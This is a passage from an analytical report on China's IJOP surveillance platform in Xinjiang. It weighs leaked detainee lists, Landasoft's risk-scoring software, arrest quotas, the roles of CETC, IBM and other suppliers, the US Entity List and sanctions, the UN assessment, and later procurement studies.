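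Human Rights Watch tested the list in several ways. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives. Of 27 Chinese mobile numbers, 14 belonged to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to be those of Uyghurs from Aksu. Human Rights Watch also searched for court judgments on 20 people with recorded crimes and found none, although the public database is far from complete. The best confirmation came when researchers rang a foreign number in the entry for a woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms T, and her sister answered. The platform had flagged Ms T for "links to sensitive countries" because she received four calls from that number in March 2017. The entry gives the length of the calls to the second.

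Most people on the list had been flagged because of their relationships or communications, or because they had travelled or stayed with someone the authorities suspected. Many of the other reasons match the app's alerts, such as a phone registered to someone else or a period "off-grid". Officials also recorded much vaguer reasons, including "unstable thoughts", "complex social ties", being generally untrustworthy, and being born after the 1980s. One man had not paid the rent on his land. Another had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s and let his wife wear a veil in the early 2000s. A woman had made one visit to Kashgar and spent one night in Hotan, both in 2013.

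Terrorism or extremism is the listed reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions. Around a fifth of these people had allegedly downloaded or shared forbidden material. The rest were related to someone who had allegedly done so, or to someone detained for terrorism or extremism. Officials did not accuse any of them of committing, supporting or planning violence. The spreadsheet has only a sentence or two on each person, so the authorities could have left out more serious evidence, though they included details as minor as the length of Ms T's phone calls.

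The list covers only people who went to the camps, so it can't show how many others officials flagged and released. Another leaked file, the Karakax List from around June 2019, also refers repeatedly to the IJOP, but it covers a later stage, when officials were deciding whether to keep people in detention. The platform's data also affected people who were never detained. Officials used it to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, according to government reports that Human Rights Watch cites.

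### Tags and scores

The Associated Press, a US news agency, published more detail about the software in September 2025. Kang's *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (2025) draws on interviews with 16 former Xinjiang police officers, officials and engineers, and on a leaked copy of software by Landasoft, the Shanghai company whose product he says powered the IJOP. Kang's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* (2025) explains that the agency also had a large database and more than 20,000 of Landasoft's internal emails. Reporters searched for the phone numbers that appeared in this material and compared the material with public records.

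Freelance journalist Yael Grauer obtained the Landasoft emails and database. According to the Xinjiang Documentation Project at the University of British Columbia, she had also obtained more than 400,000 Urumqi police reports from Landasoft for The Intercept's investigation. The two investigations therefore support each other less strongly than they would if their sources were unrelated.

Kang describes a process in which the software drew on a central police database to build a file on each person and add tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators then questioned people, worked out a risk score and decided whom to detain. They often used a 100-point scale and deducted points for having a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. A 30-year-old Uyghur therefore lost points for both age and ethnicity, regardless of what he had done. The Xinjiang government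 told the Associated Press that it does not target any ethnicity, but that is hard to reconcile with deducting points for being Uyghur.

The system also made mistakes. A former officer who checked people's identity cards found that the cameras had often misidentified them. Landasoft's emails show engineers hurrying to fix a bug "to release hundreds of people categorized as high-risk". Kang does not say whether the bug had put those people in that category by mistake or only delayed their release.

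Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, said that officers were told that "computers cannot lie" and that the platform's targets were "absolutely correct". In February 2018, the IJOP flagged Parida Qabylqai, a Kazakh pharmacist at a military hospital, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. Her boss thought it was a mistake until he looked her up in the system and found her name. An officer then gave her a confession to sign. She said the authorities told her that "they didn't need to explain anything" because the IJOP had listed her.

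### Software, officials and quotas

Kang writes that the platform had "the authority to trigger arrests", but in the process he describes, administrators make the decision. Human Rights Watch similarly reported in 2018 that officials considered the platform's data alongside other information, including how a person behaved in study meetings. The wide differences between Hotan and Kizilsu also suggest that a flag did not automatically lead to a camp. Human Rights Watch found no sign that courts or prosecutors approved these detentions, although article 37 of the constitution requires one of them to approve an arrest.

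Officials had limited freedom, however. The Party command gave them deadlines, told them how to treat different tags and required them to intern anyone they could not clear. Cooperating did not keep them safe, either. Liu Yuliang, a former civil servant, told Kang about a young police officer who was flagged after sending many people to the camps. Liu was too frightened to object and went along with the arrest.

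Arrest quotas may have mattered as much as the platform's flags. Kalbinur Sidik, a teacher whom the authorities put in charge of her apartment building in Urumqi, told the Associated Press that officials set arrest targets, and five other former officers and administrators said the same. In May 2017 Sidik watched a local official click a button marked "Push Alert" in a Landasoft program, which filled the screen with the names of people to be detained and interrogated. Attendance at her compound's compulsory flag-raising ceremony later fell from 400 to just over 100.

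An official who worked with the IJOP gave Human Rights Watch a separate account of quotas in 2019. The official said that the first people arrested had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or taken part in riots. Then every area received a quota, and "we began to arrest people randomly". Officials took in drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people they considered lazy, and accused them of extremism. The evidence for quotas is testimony, and the four bulletins do not contain one. Officials could have made arrests like these without the platform, but if they did have quotas, its lists of suspects would have been a convenient way to fill them.

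The same official said the work later became a formality. At first, when officials marked a flagged person as suspicious, the village committee and police took that person into custody. Later, officials rarely marked anyone. If the system had lost track of a villager, they would visit and ask, "You didn't go anywhere?" As long as the villager agreed, they wrote in the app that he had been working in the fields and everything was fine. They had too many alerts to check properly, and the official said everyone wanted to leave.

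## The companies behind it and the international response

The evidence points to two different builders of the IJOP. The procurement notices that Human Rights Watch collected for its 2018 report list Xinjiang Lianhai Chuangzhi, a wholly owned subsidiary of the military contractor CETC, as the supplier. (Human Rights Watch spells the last word "Cangzhi", but the Chinese characters read "Chuangzhi".) The emails and software leaked to the Associated Press point to Landasoft, a Shanghai company that used to sell IBM products.

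### CETC and Landasoft

As well as Xinjiang Lianhai, CETC fully owned Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering when that company developed the police app. An important component of the app is AcroPhone, a communications system that both CETC and Hebei Far East listed as a product on their websites. CETC also made the checkpoint doors that read people's phones. Human Rights Watch wrote to the chairmen of CETC and Hebei Far East about the app and the platform, but had received no answer when it published its findings in 2019.

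Kang writes that Landasoft's software "powered" the IJOP. The company signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, months before CETC announced its contract and almost a year before the first procurement notices for the IJOP. Landasoft did not respond to the Associated Press.

Kang does not mention CETC, and Human Rights Watch's 2018 report does not mention Landasoft. The two accounts may describe different layers of one system. CETC could have been the main contractor, responsible for the regional platform and the app, while Landasoft supplied the program that sorted people into categories. The Landasoft program that Kalbinur Sidik saw in an Urumqi office, with its "Push Alert" button, would fit this arrangement. Landasoft may instead have built an earlier or more local system that exchanged data with the IJOP, and its users may have called both by the same name. The layered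 explanation is plausible but unproven, because neither account cites a contract or email that links the two companies.

### IBM and i2

IBM is connected to the platform through Landasoft. In 2011 IBM bought i2, whose software helps investigators find and chart links between people, phone numbers, bank accounts and events. IBM licensed Landasoft to sell i2 to the Chinese police. After several years as a reseller, Landasoft released its own similar product and promoted it in April 2015 at a closed-door exposition in Xinjiang. Nureli Abliz, then an engineer for the regional government, told Kang he had thought "this was the end of humanity" when he saw the stand.

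Kang concludes from leaked emails and records that Landasoft copied i2. A Landasoft project manager wrote that "the platform is developed based on i2", which could mean that it imitated i2 or was built around parts that Landasoft had once been licensed to sell. The software also used i2's data visualisation system, which suggests that Landasoft took more than the general idea.

IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and knew of no dealings between Landasoft and the Xinjiang police. It also said it had prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 and had no record of anyone selling i2 to the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau. The Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, a companion to Kang's article, reports that leaked emails show IBM's agents in China selling i2 to the Xinjiang police during the 2010s. IBM's statement about its records could still be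 accurate if they list only the agent and not the final customer. But if the agents kept selling to the police after 2015, IBM's ban did not work.

IBM promoted the idea behind the IJOP, though none of this shows that the company built the platform or knew what Landasoft was building. In August 2009, a month after the Urumqi riots, IBM published a pamphlet that mentioned the riots and promised Chinese officials that its technology could "prevent problems before they happen". According to three engineers who then worked for the Xinjiang government, officials had concluded that the police missed the warning signs because they could not identify the Uyghurs they considered separatists, terrorists or religious extremists. The region's police and data systems already ran on American technology, but the databases were unconnected. Officials began to combine records from banks, railways and phone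 companies, and demanded information on suspects' relatives going back three generations.

### Companies that sold ordinary equipment

The Xinjiang police also used many other companies' products, which were not made for the IJOP. Engineers told Kang that the authorities preferred Chinese hardware but could not replace foreign software, including servers and databases from Oracle and Microsoft and cloud software from VMware. The Associated Press also found products from Intel, Nvidia, Seagate, Western Digital, the mapping company Esri and the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher in Xinjiang's policing and data systems.

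The strength of this evidence varies widely. Sidik remembers seeing the logos of Oracle, Microsoft and Intel on screens at her district office, but Microsoft and Intel logos appear on office computers all over the world. Procurement records and a leaked database are better evidence that the police used Oracle and Microsoft software. Dell and its then subsidiary VMware sold cloud software and storage to police, and to organisations that gave police data, in Tibet and Xinjiang as late as 2022. The detentions were widely known by then, which makes it harder for Dell to argue that it could not have foreseen how its products would be used. Dell says it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with US export controls.

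Landasoft also bought software from Pivotal, an American cloud company, and in 2018 opened accounts with Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. Amazon said Landasoft used "very limited cloud services for a brief period" and did not use them for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft said Landasoft had signed up through a self-service portal, since retired, and that any Landasoft data had been deleted.

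Hikvision, a Chinese camera manufacturer, was more closely involved than most equipment suppliers. According to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022), the surveillance trade publication IPVM analysed the Xinjiang Police Files, a separate leak from police bureaus in the region, and found that footage from Hikvision equipment had led to the detention of specific Uyghurs. In some cases, IPVM could identify the camera by its serial number. *Surveillance Tech Series*, by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, a campaign group in Washington, says that police use Hikvision's cameras and software as part of the IJOP. This is likely, since the platform takes in camera footage, but supplying one of its sources of data is different from building the system that flags people.

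### The correction about Megvii

The first version of Human Rights Watch's 2019 report wrongly linked the IJOP app to Megvii, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, because the app contained code from Megvii's facial recognition product, Face++. Human Rights Watch later corrected the report because the code was inoperable. Programmers often leave unused code in an app, so the Face++ code does not show that Megvii worked with the police. The correction does not settle whether Megvii supplied the Xinjiang authorities in other ways. A few months later, the US government penalised the company without mentioning the app.

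### The US Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports of American goods, software and technology to named organisations. A committee from five government departments can add an organisation by majority vote if the committee finds "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation acts against US security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to supply that organisation, and the department often reviews applications with a presumption of refusal.

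The US Bureau of Industry and Security put Hebei Far East, the maker of the police app, on its Entity List before Human Rights Watch published anything about the app, and for an unrelated reason. The Bureau's *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018) accuses the company of helping to obtain American goods illicitly for unauthorised military use in China. The Xinjiang listings began a year later with *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), which covers the region's police and eight companies. The Bureau added Xinjiang Lianhai in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021), nearly five years after the first IJOP notices and more than three years after Human Rights Watch named the company. It added more entities in *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024).

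| Date | Relevant additions | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2018 | Hebei Far East; four CETC research institutes and their subsidiaries | Illicit procurement for military use, or a risk of military use |
| 9 October 2019 | Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, 18 subordinate bureaus and the Xinjiang Police College; Dahua, Hikvision, iFlytek, Megvii, Meiya Pico, SenseTime, Yitu and Yixin | Implicated in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Muslim minorities |
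| 12 July 2021 | Xinjiang Lianhai; the China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology, a CETC research institute; 12 other companies linked to Xinjiang | Implicated in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Muslim minorities |
| December 2024 | Two Chinese organisations, including the camera maker Uniview | Enabling human rights abuses |

Landasoft is not among the organisations added in 2018, 2019 or 2021. If the Associated Press is right about Landasoft's role, the United States restricted exports to many companies that were less important to the IJOP.

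The government justified the Xinjiang listings with a single general sentence that covers every organisation in the group. It does not mention the IJOP or describe what each company did. The government may have detailed evidence, but the listings are not independent proof that any of these companies helped build the platform.

### Sanctions on officials

On 9 July 2020 the US Treasury used the Global Magnitsky programme to sanction the Xinjiang Public Security Bureau, Chen Quanguo, Zhu Hailun and two police leaders, Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun. The sanctions freeze any property they have in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them. Human Rights Watch had asked governments in 2019 to sanction Chen in this way.

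The Treasury cited the IJOP as one reason for sanctioning the police. It described the IJOP as an AI-assisted system that had created biometric records for millions of Uyghurs and used surveillance data to identify potential threats. This description goes further than the public evidence. The authorities did collect biometric data on that scale, but it is not clear that the IJOP itself holds DNA profiles or iris scans.

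The European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States announced sanctions together on 22 March 2021. The EU, Britain and Canada all listed the officials Zhu Hailun, Wang Mingshan, Wang Junzheng and Chen Mingguo, and the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state paramilitary organisation that runs cities and farms in the region. The United States added Wang Junzheng and Chen Mingguo to its earlier list. The other three did not list Chen Quanguo, the most powerful official in Xinjiang.

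China retaliated the same day with sanctions on four organisations and ten people in Europe, including members of the European Parliament and Adrian Zenz, who had helped to authenticate the China Cables. Over the following days it also sanctioned British, American and Canadian critics. In May 2021 the European Parliament stopped work on ratifying an investment agreement with China while the sanctions on its members remained. China lifted those sanctions in April 2025. There is no sign that the dispute changed how the police used the IJOP.

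### The UN assessment

OHCHR, the UN human rights office, published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, minutes before Michelle Bachelet's term as High Commissioner ended. OHCHR concluded that the government had committed serious human rights violations while applying its counter-terrorism and "counter-extremism" policies. It said the arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". It did not call the policies genocide, although the US government had done so in January 2021.

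For its assessment, OHCHR interviewed 40 former residents and examined Chinese laws, official documents, satellite images and leaked records. It described surveillance that combined cameras, checkpoints and access to people's phones and financial histories with big-data analysis. It had no access to the IJOP's servers or records. The assessment is therefore important as a legal judgement on the policies the platform served, but it adds little technical evidence about the platform itself. OHCHR also recommended that companies in the surveillance industry check more carefully whether their products could contribute to abuses.

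China rejected the OHCHR assessment in a long reply published alongside it, saying that OHCHR had relied on disinformation from anti-China forces, presumed China guilty and distorted its laws. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the findings. The vote was a diplomatic victory for China, but the Council did not judge whether the findings were correct.

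### China's defence

The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press that it uses surveillance technology to "prevent and combat terrorist and criminal activity". It said it respects privacy and legal rights and does not target any ethnic group, and that there is "absolutely no such thing" as large-scale human rights violations in the region. It added that Western countries use the same kinds of technology, and called the United States "a true surveillance state".

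China faced deadly attacks, and any government would want to prevent more. The comparison with Western countries is also partly fair. The Chinese police took the idea of intelligence-led policing from Britain and bought much of their early technology from American companies. Kang notes that US authorities now use AI systems to help track and detain migrants.

But the comparison with other countries' use of cameras and databases justifies the tools much better than it justifies what officials did with them. Critics object mainly to the internment of people without charge, on grounds as slight as a phone call abroad. China's defence would be much stronger if it published evidence that the platform's flags had identified people planning violence, but the two successes that the Xinjiang police publicised involved ordinary crimes.

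### What the sanctions changed

The US measures most clearly affected American companies. Kang writes that the flow of American technology to the Chinese police "slowed considerably" from 2019. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three biggest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until the sanctions. Thermo Fisher stopped selling its products in Xinjiang in 2021.

It is much less clear that the Xinjiang police found it harder to buy equipment. The IJOP was running by 2017, before any of the sanctions over Xinjiang. Export controls make it harder for a Chinese manufacturer to buy American parts, but they do not stop it from selling to Chinese police, and American parts matter less as Chinese substitutes improve.

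Kondi (2026) tested this in *Monitoring the Frontier*, a C4ADS study of government procurement records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. She concludes that China's growing domestic industry "increasingly limits the reach" of controls that target only named foreign manufacturers. The projects rely largely on Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment despite US sanctions on both. Kondi recommends putting more pressure on distributors and on the organisations that use the equipment.

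For Xinjiang, *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) covers 112,077 records from September 2020 to April 2025, plus 21,572 from the Production and Construction Corps. Kondi searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and selected the records that contained at least two, because a single term could easily have come from an order for school computers or traffic lights.

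Kondi's search found 368 surveillance contracts in Xinjiang, about 0.3 per cent of the records. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) lists the leading suppliers as Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology with 14 contracts, the regional branch of China Mobile with 10 and CCS Public Information Industry with seven. These three account for only 8 per cent of the total, so the police and other agencies evidently have many suppliers to choose from, and sanctioning any one supplier would probably do little. Most of the Xinjiang contracts named a buyer other than a public security bureau. The bureaus were the named buyers in 55 contracts, or 15 per cent, although Kondi calls them the main buyers of surveillance equipment across the four regions.

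The records show that purchases continued under sanctions, but not how much the sanctions reduced them, because the records begin almost a year after the October 2019 listings. Counting contracts also gives a few cameras the same weight as a citywide network. Kondi acknowledges that the authorities may not publish the most sensitive contracts, which would probably include any for the IJOP.

Buyers in Xinjiang were still seeking American technology in 2024. C4ADS found a contract from October of that year for a "smart campus" at a vocational school in Yanqi County, worth about $113,000. It specifies computers with Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards, along with 15 Hikvision face recognition devices for controlling the canteen and buildings, each able to store 50,000 faces. The system would send an alert with a photograph when a student breaks a curfew. The graphics cards are ordinary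 consumer models, well below the level at which the United States restricts exports of AI chips, so those restrictions do little to prevent this kind of surveillance. The contract does not prove that the equipment was delivered, and C4ADS does not connect the school's system to the IJOP.

### Whether the platform still runs

There is no strong public evidence that the IJOP is still operating, or that the authorities have shut it down. C4ADS described it in the present tense in May 2026, but in an introduction that gave background to its findings on data centres. Kang's account of the software concerns the crackdown that began in late 2016, and the leaked bulletins and detainee list predate his article by several years.

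According to C4ADS, the authorities gradually wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and moved towards a more dispersed system of forced labour. A platform that sent out thousands of names a week for internment would then be less useful in its original form, but the records it collected would still help officials decide who may travel, which households to visit and whom to question again.

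The police probably still pool data on Xinjiang's residents in some form, since orders for cameras, face recognition and data centres have continued. They may do so through the IJOP, an updated version of it or a replacement with another name. A recent alert, a maintenance contract that names the platform or testimony from an official who has used it since 2020 would help settle the question.
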